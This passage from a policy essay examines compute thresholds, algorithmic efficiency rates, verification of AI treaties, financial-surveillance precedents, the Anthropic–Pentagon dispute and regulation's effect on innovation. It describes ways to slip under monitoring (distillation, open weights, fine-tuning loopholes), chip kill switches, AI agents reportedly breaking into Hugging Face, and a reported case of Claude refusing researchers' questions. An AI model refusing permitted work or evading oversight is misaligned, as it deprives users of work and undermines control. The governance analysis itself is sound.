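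The pooling of volunteers' computers is a less urgent worry. Pooling enough of them would involve thousands of people, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice. Pooling alone therefore gives governments little reason to inspect people's homes.

### One server against a fixed cap

Better training methods are a stronger reason to expect monitoring to spread. Eight H100s fill one standard server, which MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. In a 2025 talk, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, put the cost of eight such chips at $200,000 to $300,000. If they run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform about

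8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

That is a fortieth of the treaty's cap. Now suppose that the compute needed for any given ability falls *r*-fold every year. The server will be able to train the equal of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model after

ln 40 / ln *r* years.

Matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today requires a 4,000-fold improvement, so ln 4,000 replaces ln 40.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until one server matches today's 10²⁴ model | Years until it matches today's 10²⁶ model |
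|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| 3-fold | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 60-fold | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The top row uses the annual halving assumed earlier for illustration. The other rows use researchers' estimates, all of which are faster.

The middle column is less worrying than the right-hand one, because companies already sell models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and society has coped with them. The right-hand column shows that if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP turned out to be dangerous, governments would have between two and eight years before a small company could train an equally capable one on a single server. Cheaper chips would shorten that period for anyone with a fixed budget, since the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year.

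### Why the estimates disagree

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the study covered 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pre-training. It therefore provides little evidence about the post-training improvements behind recent models that reason step by step.

The sixfold estimate appeared in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that

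*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). They found a Δ*b* of 0.297 and a *k* of 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

The weak point is *k*. Measuring it required models of different sizes built in the same way, and the researchers had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. The value from LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold yearly fall, and the value from LLaMA 3.1 implies a twentyfold one. Allowing for statistical error as well, the researchers report a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

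MIRI's estimate measures something slightly different, which its post calls catch-up: how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls once some model has reached it. For each score, the post fits a line through the models that used the least compute. The weighted average of the slopes is a 60-fold reduction a year, and the median is 16-fold. The slopes ranged from twofold at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, because each line is based on only a few models. The post forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

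Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the sixfold estimate, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. He added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. But the two sides' views were closer than their headline numbers were. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and when asked for a prediction about one Chinese model, he expected someone to match its score within a year using about a thirteenth of the compute.

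Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI trends, reviews the literature and puts the rate at tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. On that range, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ would stay out of a single server's reach for between 11 months and five years. A treaty negotiated over several years might be obsolete on this measure before it took effect.

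### Whether progress would keep this pace under a treaty

Researchers measured all these rates during a boom, and a treaty would end the boom. This is the supporters' best reply.

Some methods bring large gains only in large training runs, which a cap would forbid. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed by 10 to 50 times at large scale, but far less in small experiments, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better methods might have cut the compute needed only 20-fold for tiny models of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from better hardware. For the large models of 2023, it estimates a thousands-fold reduction.

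This helps supporters less than it seems to. A single server running for 90 days performs over a million times as many operations as those tiny models require, so most of the efficiency gains would apply to it. Epoch AI calculates that the study's results imply progress of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, it would take 4.6 years before a 90-day run on the server could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model. The study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure is a long extrapolation.

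A cap might also slow catch-up because small developers would have no new large models to copy. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including some written by larger models. Without new large models, this model-written data would improve more slowly, although existing models would remain available.

Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to the transformer. A regulator who planned for a steady threefold decline might see almost no change for four years and then a tenfold drop in a single year.

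Whether monitoring can stay limited to large data centres depends on which danger governments want to prevent. Better methods also help companies with large data centres, so under a rule that merely required testing, the most capable models would probably still come from the largest sites. Inspectors can stay at those sites if the danger comes from a model being more capable than all others. But if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, that ability will reach smaller machines however far ahead the leaders are. A strict cap creates a further problem because it holds back the largest sites. A secret project with better methods might then have the most capable model in the world, rather than a cheaper copy of an old one.

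### What a training threshold does not count

Developers can improve a model after training it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a model's abilities improve when it does more computation before answering. A model trained just below a threshold might therefore outperform one trained above it if it uses more computation to answer. Limits on post-training would address part of this problem, and MIRI's draft sets one at 10²³ FLOP. Limiting how much computation a finished model may use per answer would be far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor the model's use.

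Running models for millions of customers still takes large data centres, but somebody who wants help with one dangerous task needs only one copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that small models already run on laptops, and concludes that governments might need to monitor such computers if a model that small ever posed a catastrophic risk.

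Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, is another way to stay under the threshold. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT using 3 per cent of the training compute. If lawmakers count only the compute used to train the copy, a powerful model can fall under the threshold. They could add the compute used for the original, but someone who had secretly collected its outputs would be unlikely to report it. The company that owns the original can look for customers who send suspiciously many questions, but that means monitoring its customers more closely.

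Open-weight models are the hardest case for oversight. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can adapt the model with far less compute than it took to train, skipping the stage that inspectors can most easily find. Limits on training runs would not apply to a model that already existed, and chip inspections would catch only the largest users. To enforce a ban on a published model, governments would have to find out who had downloaded it and what was on their computers.

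Oversight can therefore be limited to a few companies only until a model's weights are published. A rule requiring tests before publication would intrude only on the developer. It could hinder the many harmless uses that depend on open weights, and it could not bind a government that refuses to sign. But rejecting both testing before publication and policing afterwards would in effect let everyone have whatever a developer chooses to release.

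### What each response would intrude on

Governments could respond to falling compute needs by lowering the threshold. If those needs fell sixfold each year, governments would have to divide the threshold by six each year to keep the same abilities out of reach. At that rate, MIRI's limit of 16 unregistered chips would fall to a single chip in about a year and a half. Inspectors would then have to check gaming computers owned by private individuals. MIRI supports strict limits, but it makes a significant concession to the critics in its 2026 summary of its verification report. The summary says that most ordinary processors and graphics chips outside data centres need no monitoring for now, but that states will eventually have to adjust what they count as AI hardware.

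Controlling the sale of chips is much less intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips from the factory works almost as well for small quantities as for large ones, because so few companies make them. The burden falls on manufacturers and buyers, and nobody has to search for hidden buildings. But a register that starts today misses chips already sold. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which would matter more as training got cheaper.

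Restricting research would address the cause, but it would also do the most to turn oversight of machines into surveillance of people. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt must cover compute, algorithms and data together, since progress in one can cancel out limits on another. The paper doesn't recommend particular restrictions, but it lists 28 possible ways of checking compliance, including search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering.

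In his earlier talk, Scher said such checks might involve inspectors interviewing researchers who had left AI companies about their current work. Governments could also track where these researchers worked, place auditors inside companies, and borrow the methods used to stop intelligence officers from defecting. By his rough count, the leading companies employ 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and about 100,000 people work in the field more broadly. That is far fewer people than Bostrom's panopticon would cover, but they would be watched because of what they know, and most of them would have done nothing wrong.

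Publication of research would be a further problem. Scher calls a research ban "only a little crazy" and cites precedents. The most extreme is the American doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", or classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. He concedes that no binding court decision has settled whether this is constitutional. Nuclear secrets also interested few people outside weapons laboratories, but a cheaper way to train models would interest every company that uses AI.

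Scher admits that verifying the ban is one of the plan's weakest points. MIRI suggests automated code reviews that would alert a human only when necessary. These would protect honest researchers' secrets better than a human reader would, though the researchers would still have to submit their work. If AI systems came to do most of the research, watching researchers would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to find out whether anyone was asking a model to help improve AI, and the evidence would be in people's conversations with it.

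Governments could instead choose whom to regulate by company size, for example by annual spending on AI research. Officials would mostly need to see accounts, and the rule would cover only a few large firms. It would not go out of date when methods improved. But it would miss a small laboratory with an unusually good idea, and a government could hide its own programme by keeping it off any company's books.

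A rule could instead be based on tested ability, which is closer to what people fear. It could apply to any model that gave real help with biological weapons, whatever its size. But officials cannot test a model before it exists, or one that its developer has not declared. To be sure of catching every dangerous model, they would again have to find small developers.

Finally, governments could accept that abilities will spread and use the time before they do. On the sixfold estimate, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a 10²⁶ model would take nearly five years to reach a single server, provided nobody published or stole the weights. In that time, hospitals could fix many known software flaws, and companies that sell DNA could check their orders for dangerous sequences. These measures need no surveillance of private computers, though the checks would burden the companies. Vaccines would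 take longer to reach everyone, and none of these defences would stop a superintelligence of the kind MIRI fears.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Although thresholds go out of date quickly, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a limited use of them in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They treat compute as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, such as tests of their abilities, and they would update the threshold over time. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it, neither of which is true of a model's abilities.

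The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommended that they adjust them as the field changes.

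Work since then has strengthened her case against fixed numbers. Most newer estimates of efficiency gains are higher than the threefold rate current when she wrote, and developers now gain more from computation after training. But her objection is weaker against a filter than against a ban. A filter that misses some dangerous models can still find most of the new ones at the frontier, and inspectors can correct a false alarm by testing the model, whereas a ban has no second stage to correct its mistakes.

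Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations in a run by the improvement in methods. This would keep a threshold current if governments could agree on how much methods have improved, but so far they have not been able to. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the threefold annual rate and 2.2 × 10²⁶ at the sixfold rate. Only the second figure would cross a threshold of 10²⁶, so each government would have an incentive to prefer whichever estimate exempted its own companies.

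A simpler method is to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used in these runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ operations would soon cover companies well behind the leaders. Officials who want to monitor only the frontier therefore need to keep raising the threshold, and monitoring can then stay at large data centres for as long as the most capable models are trained there. Keeping a particular ability away from everyone would instead require lowering the threshold repeatedly. At the estimated rates, monitoring could then stay at large data centres for only a few years, unless governments also restricted research.

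## Whether powers granted for AI safety would stay limited to it

Even if inspectors never looked beyond large data centres, officials could misuse what they learned there. They might pass it to spies, use it to punish a company they disliked, or gradually add new purposes to the law. No AI inspectorate exists yet, so there is no direct evidence of whether this would happen. The closest precedent is international finance, which is also the source of the know-your-customer idea in AI policy.

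### How banks came to report on their customers

In 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to stop drug dealers from hiding their profits. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, notes in *Strategies on anti-money laundering have failed* (2019) that they bypassed the usual treaty process. The FATF published forty recommendations in 1990. Under national laws based on them, banks must verify who their customers are, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, usually without telling the customer.

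The recommendations are not legally binding and the FATF has only about 40 members, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. Governments review one another's compliance, and the FATF publishes lists of countries with serious failings. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Looney, in a thesis for Central European University, points out that almost all developing countries have no say in the standards but risk losing access to finance if they ignore them. An AI standard could spread in the same way if countries that ignored it had trouble buying chips.

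The system's purpose also expanded. The FATF extended its standards from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, to terrorist financing in 2001, and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Each addition was reasonable, and cheap because banks were already collecting the information. Some governments used the rules on terrorist financing to harass charities that criticised them. The FATF has acknowledged this problem and revised its guidance.

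### What financial surveillance cost and achieved

American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and most of the customers reported will never know. The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of records a customer has shared with a bank.

Some people have lost access to banking altogether. A bank that faces large fines for serving a criminal may find it cheaper to drop a whole group of customers than to check each one. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. A cloud provider under similar pressure might refuse customers in Mogadishu rather than investigate them.

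Pol made the best-known estimate of the benefits in *Anti-money laundering* (2020). He calculated that the policy helps authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1 per cent, and costs businesses more than $300 billion, according to the passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Several objections apply:

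- Pol himself warns that the data are "poorly validated" and his findings cannot be definitive, as The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering* quotes him.
- Nobody knows how much criminals earn. But even if the true figure were $1 trillion, the authorities would be intercepting only 0.3 per cent.
- Banks would carry out some of these checks anyway, to protect themselves from fraud.
- Seizing money is only one aim. A report may help to convict a kidnapper without recovering the ransom, and the rules may deter some crimes altogether.

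The last objection is the most serious, because Pol's figures do not measure deterrence. If preventing a dollar of criminal income is worth a dollar, the rules would have to deter about 10 per cent of the $3 trillion to justify their cost. That is possible, but *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025) reports that Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence and found no sign that the laws had deterred laundering. One reason they give is that the United States and other rich countries never implemented important parts of the system. In March 2025, for example, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners.

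Financial surveillance therefore lasted and expanded for over three decades without anyone showing that it worked. An AI inspectorate might also survive poor results, especially if its supporters could credit it for every year without a disaster. The comparison is weaker on cost and exclusion, because banks have to screen billions of payments by ordinary people, whereas a rule for large buyers of compute would cover a few dozen companies. That difference would start to shrink if governments lowered the threshold to include smaller buyers.

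### The search of SWIFT records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT kept copies of its records in the United States, where the Treasury could subpoena them. Newspapers revealed the secret programme in 2006, and Belgium's privacy regulator then concluded that SWIFT had broken European data protection rules.

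SWIFT later arranged to store messages between European banks only in Europe, so the United States needed European consent to keep getting them. The European Parliament rejected an interim deal in February 2010 and obtained better terms in an agreement that took effect that August. American officials may search the data only for terrorism, and only with a reason to suspect a link to it. Europol, the EU's police agency, must approve each request for data, and an EU official in Washington can block individual searches. The Treasury must delete unused data after five years.

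These safeguards had mixed success. Joint reviews have generally found that the searches were limited to terrorism, so this programme stayed closer to its purpose than the FATF did. But in 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the American requests were too vague to check properly, and that Europol had approved them anyway. Europol had a reason to be lenient because it also received leads from the programme. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had accessed SWIFT's data outside the programme. The European Commission found no proof of a breach and kept the agreement.

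Europe got these terms because it controlled servers that the United States needed. Most countries would have no such leverage over an AI inspectorate, so they would need to secure safeguards before joining.

### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty was narrow, but the identity checks applied to accounts of any size, even free trials. Since providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, they would have had to question American customers too. Heim and colleagues' version, limited to direct buyers of large amounts of compute, would have avoided most of these checks.

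The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty. He left in place an order from his first term that was the basis for the identity checks. A future administration could therefore revive the broader identity checks more easily than the reporting duty aimed at dangerous AI.

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) examines objections to monitoring compute. They concern who would do the checking, how officials would keep the information secure, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or property rights. In American law, the answer to the privacy question probably depends on what officials collect. A cloud provider's bills resemble the bank records in *Miller*, which the government could obtain without a warrant. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018),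 the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, even though the phone company held them. Records that revealed a person's life in similar detail might get the same protection, and the case for protecting the content of customers' files is stronger.

Monitoring devices built into chips also raise the question of whether the government may force a company to help. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI paid someone else to break in before the court could decide. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar resistance from chip users, even if the devices collect nothing private. They recommend recording only limited information, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. But they would allow snapshots of a model's weights, even though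 the weights are the secret a developer most wants to protect and a hash of them would be safer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that oversees AI will also want to use it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

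On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

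The two sides seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out the practice he feared.

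The government mainly argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had suggested in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position for a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. A Lawfare article found serious legal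 problems with the designation but agreed that Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions from largely the same facts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that the company could not reach or shut down a model once the department had installed it. It also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a contract, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

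On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at another agency. The California court had discounted this incident because that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court also found "no causal connection" between the company's public statements and the designation, which the court attributed to the failed negotiations. Anthropic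 has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The part of the dispute most relevant to international oversight is that the power expanded through a broader reading of existing law, without a new law. Congress passed the law at issue in California in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems. The department's instructions two years later described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the appeals case refers to "any person" rather than an "adversary", and the majority read it as requiring no hostile intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic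 FASCSA Designation* observes that the government may now be able to use a tool associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

The dispute involves one government and one company, and the California ruling describes no use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Still, a government that can delay a developer's safety approval would have another way to pressure it. Relying on companies to refuse would not be enough, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A limit on surveillance would be more dependable if legislators applied it to the government, whichever company's model the government used.

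### What each safeguard would prevent

An agreement could include several protections against abuse, and each addresses a different danger.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data collection | Later misuse of information that officials never had | Governments widen the rule |
| Separating inspectors from intelligence agencies | Spying under cover of inspections | Officials use their powers to punish critics |
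| Courts | Actions that exceed the law | The law is broad, or judges defer on national security |
| Expiry dates | Powers that continue because nobody reviews them | Legislators renew them routinely |
| Published audits | Concealed misuse | Auditors count activity instead of results |
| Keys held by several states | One state acting alone | One holder blocks everyone, or the holders collude |

Narrow collection is the most reliable of these safeguards, because it does not depend on officials behaving well later. If inspectors receive only a hash, a new government cannot search it for customers' names.

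Inspection needs to be kept separate from intelligence work because inspectors often rely on intelligence agencies for staff and equipment, as UNSCOM did in Iraq. The body that oversees an inspectorate should also not benefit from its findings. Europol does benefit in the SWIFT programme, where it checks US requests for financial data and also receives leads drawn from that data.

Courts gave Anthropic a public hearing and forced the government to disclose its reasons. But the final judgment in California came six months after the ban, and the law in the appeals case gave the government more discretion. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, calling the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A small company might not have survived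 the wait. An international agreement would also have to specify which court a foreign company or private individual could use, since international bodies are often immune from lawsuits in national courts.

Governments can give up emergency powers, but expiry dates work best when the public knows what the powers are used for. Section 215 of the US Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators obtain business records, and Congress had to renew it periodically. From 2006 a secret court allowed the NSA to use it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress kept renewing the section. After Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the next expiry date helped force a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The section lapsed in 2020.

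Audits can fail by measuring the wrong thing. Pol (2018) argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* that official reviews of anti-money-laundering rules label activities as "outcomes" and so miss the chance to find out whether the rules reduce crime. An AI inspectorate could likewise publish how many sites it had visited without showing whether its powers had stayed limited to AI safety. A more useful audit would list every purpose for which officials had used the data and every agency that had received it.

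### Buterin's soft pause

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a "soft pause". If AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe, governments could use a system that relies on several keys to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Buterin would turn to this only if legal liability for harm from AI proved insufficient.

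Each industrial-scale AI chip would contain a secure component that let the chip keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week. Three international bodies would each provide one signature, and at least one body would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep one chip running without allowing all of them to run. Consumer computers would be exempt.

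Under this design, officials could not use the keys to punish a single company, because switching off Anthropic's chips would also switch off those of its competitors and of the government itself. Officials would also learn nothing about what any chip was computing. But a pause would shut down a hospital's chips along with those used for a dangerous training run. A fault in the component could also give hackers the kind of kill switch that Nvidia warns about, and chips sold before the component was introduced would lack it.

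Requiring all three signatures makes a pause easy to start, perhaps too easy. Suppose that in any given week each body has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to sign because of a strike, a hack or a political quarrel. If these failures were independent, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14 per cent.

If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would be about 0.02 per cent. But a body that saw a real danger would have to persuade one of the others before it could stop the chips. The choice of rule depends on whether governments fear an unnecessary pause more than being unable to start a necessary one.

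### Whether a monopoly would need less surveillance

A more radical proposal would let only one international organisation develop the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that this would require less invasive monitoring than limits on national programmes. If states and companies keep large data centres, inspectors must check whether each large training run is permitted. Under a monopoly, nobody else would be allowed that much computing power, so inspectors would mainly need to track chips.

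An American government committee applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons in 1946. Its Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspections alone could not provide security while nations ran their own dangerous programmes, and proposed an international authority to control uranium and the most hazardous work. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan based on the report.

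The argument holds for state and company secrets as long as training an advanced model takes many chips. If a small cluster became enough, inspectors would again have to search widely. Personal privacy could suffer even before then if everyone who wanted the best AI had to send their questions to one organisation's servers. Such a monopoly could need fewer inspectors than a treaty but have access to far more people's private conversations, unless confidential computing kept it from reading them.

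The organisation's power would be a bigger problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it might seize power itself, or that a state or group of states might capture it and exclude others from its benefits. They suggest that it might lack the physical means to dominate the world, just as a scientific agency could design a warhead but have no missile to deliver it. This comparison is not very reassuring for AI, because software can attack over the internet, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

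Several major powers could each hold a key, with training runs impossible unless they all consent. This could reduce the danger, since the organisation would be unable to secretly build a model for one of them. The keys would not control how it used a model it had already trained, so that would require separate permissions. The key holders could also agree to exclude all other countries, which would have no way to stop them.

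A treaty between separate national programmes would involve more inspections, but it would leave other developers in place if one government or company abused its power. A monopoly would leave no comparable developer to turn to, so less invasive monitoring is a weak argument for one unless its members could remove its leaders, audit its work and recover the ability to build AI themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not endorse a monopoly outright, and consider it too soon to tell whether a monopoly, verified limits or a non-proliferation agreement would be most feasible.

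## What regulation has cost innovation so far

Even an inspectorate that never abused its powers could deprive people of useful products. Economists have measured how other rules affected invention, and their results range from heavy losses to a modest gain. The effect depends a great deal on who a rule covers and how its cost grows with company size.

### Europe's data protection law and the missing apps

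The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and applied it from May 2018. App developers must ask users' permission before using their data, for instance to target advertising, and must let users see, correct and erase it. The law applies to small developers, such as a student with one app, as well as to large companies such as Google.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They then modelled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. The model implies that GDPR cuts consumer surplus (what the apps are worth to users beyond what they pay) by about a third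 in the long run.

Losing a third of the apps may not have hurt users much, since most apps have few users. The new apps that were never released matter more, because nobody can predict which new apps will become popular.

The study's weak point is its comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that it had no control group and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps the law removed. Google also removes apps itself, and said it took down more than 700,000 in 2017 for breaking its rules. Removing old apps would not explain why so few new ones appeared, but other changes in the app market might. A control group would be hard to find because Europeans can download almost any app in the store.

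The modelled loss also leaves out the value of privacy. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that circulated the study, says the law made European apps less intrusive. Anyone who cares about that benefit would subtract its value from the loss.

### French firms that stayed small

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a company has 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines how firms behaved as they approached that threshold. According to ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, the study covered more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007 and measured innovation by patent applications.

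A smaller share of firms just below the size threshold innovated. When demand for their products rose, these firms also increased their innovation less than other firms did. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because firms of slightly different sizes face the same economy in the same year.

The working paper also estimates that the rule lowered innovation across the French economy by about 5.4 per cent and reduced welfare by the equivalent of 2.2 per cent of consumption. Four-fifths of the fall in innovation came from firms innovating less, and the rest from fewer firms entering and activity shifting towards smaller firms. These totals come from a model, so they are less certain than the pattern near the threshold. Patent counts also leave out many improvements, especially in software.

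The harm fell only on incremental innovation. Suppose that growing past 50 employees costs a firm €100,000 a year. An improvement worth €60,000 a year isn't worth making if the firm would have to grow past 50 employees to sell it, but a breakthrough worth €1 million still is. Aghion and colleagues conclude that a more regulated economy may innovate less but aim for more radical inventions when it does.

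A compute threshold could have a similar effect if developers stopped training just below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes also covering models that a developer trains below the threshold and then fine-tunes (trains further) with more than 15 per cent of the original compute. It puts the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at about $100 million, so fine-tuning such a model beyond the 15 per cent limit would cost over $15 million. The proposal would therefore close a loophole for large companies while affecting few small ones. Developers would still have an incentive to stay below the threshold, but it would be weaker if duties increased gradually with compute.

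### A rule that encouraged invention

Europe's carbon market requires large power plants and factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2016 the economists Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies that owned regulated plants with similar companies that did not. They found that the market had increased low-carbon patenting among the regulated companies by as much as 10 per cent, with no fall in their other patents.

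The companies may have differed in ways the comparison missed. The carbon market also gives companies a reason to invent cleaner methods, because they then need fewer permits. Many rules, such as a duty to file a report, provide no such incentive.

Some proposals for AI would reward invention in a similar way. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei suggested in his November essay blocking models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Under such a rule, a developer that found a better safety method could release its model sooner, whereas a flat cap on compute would not reward the discovery in this way.

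### What compliance costs beside training

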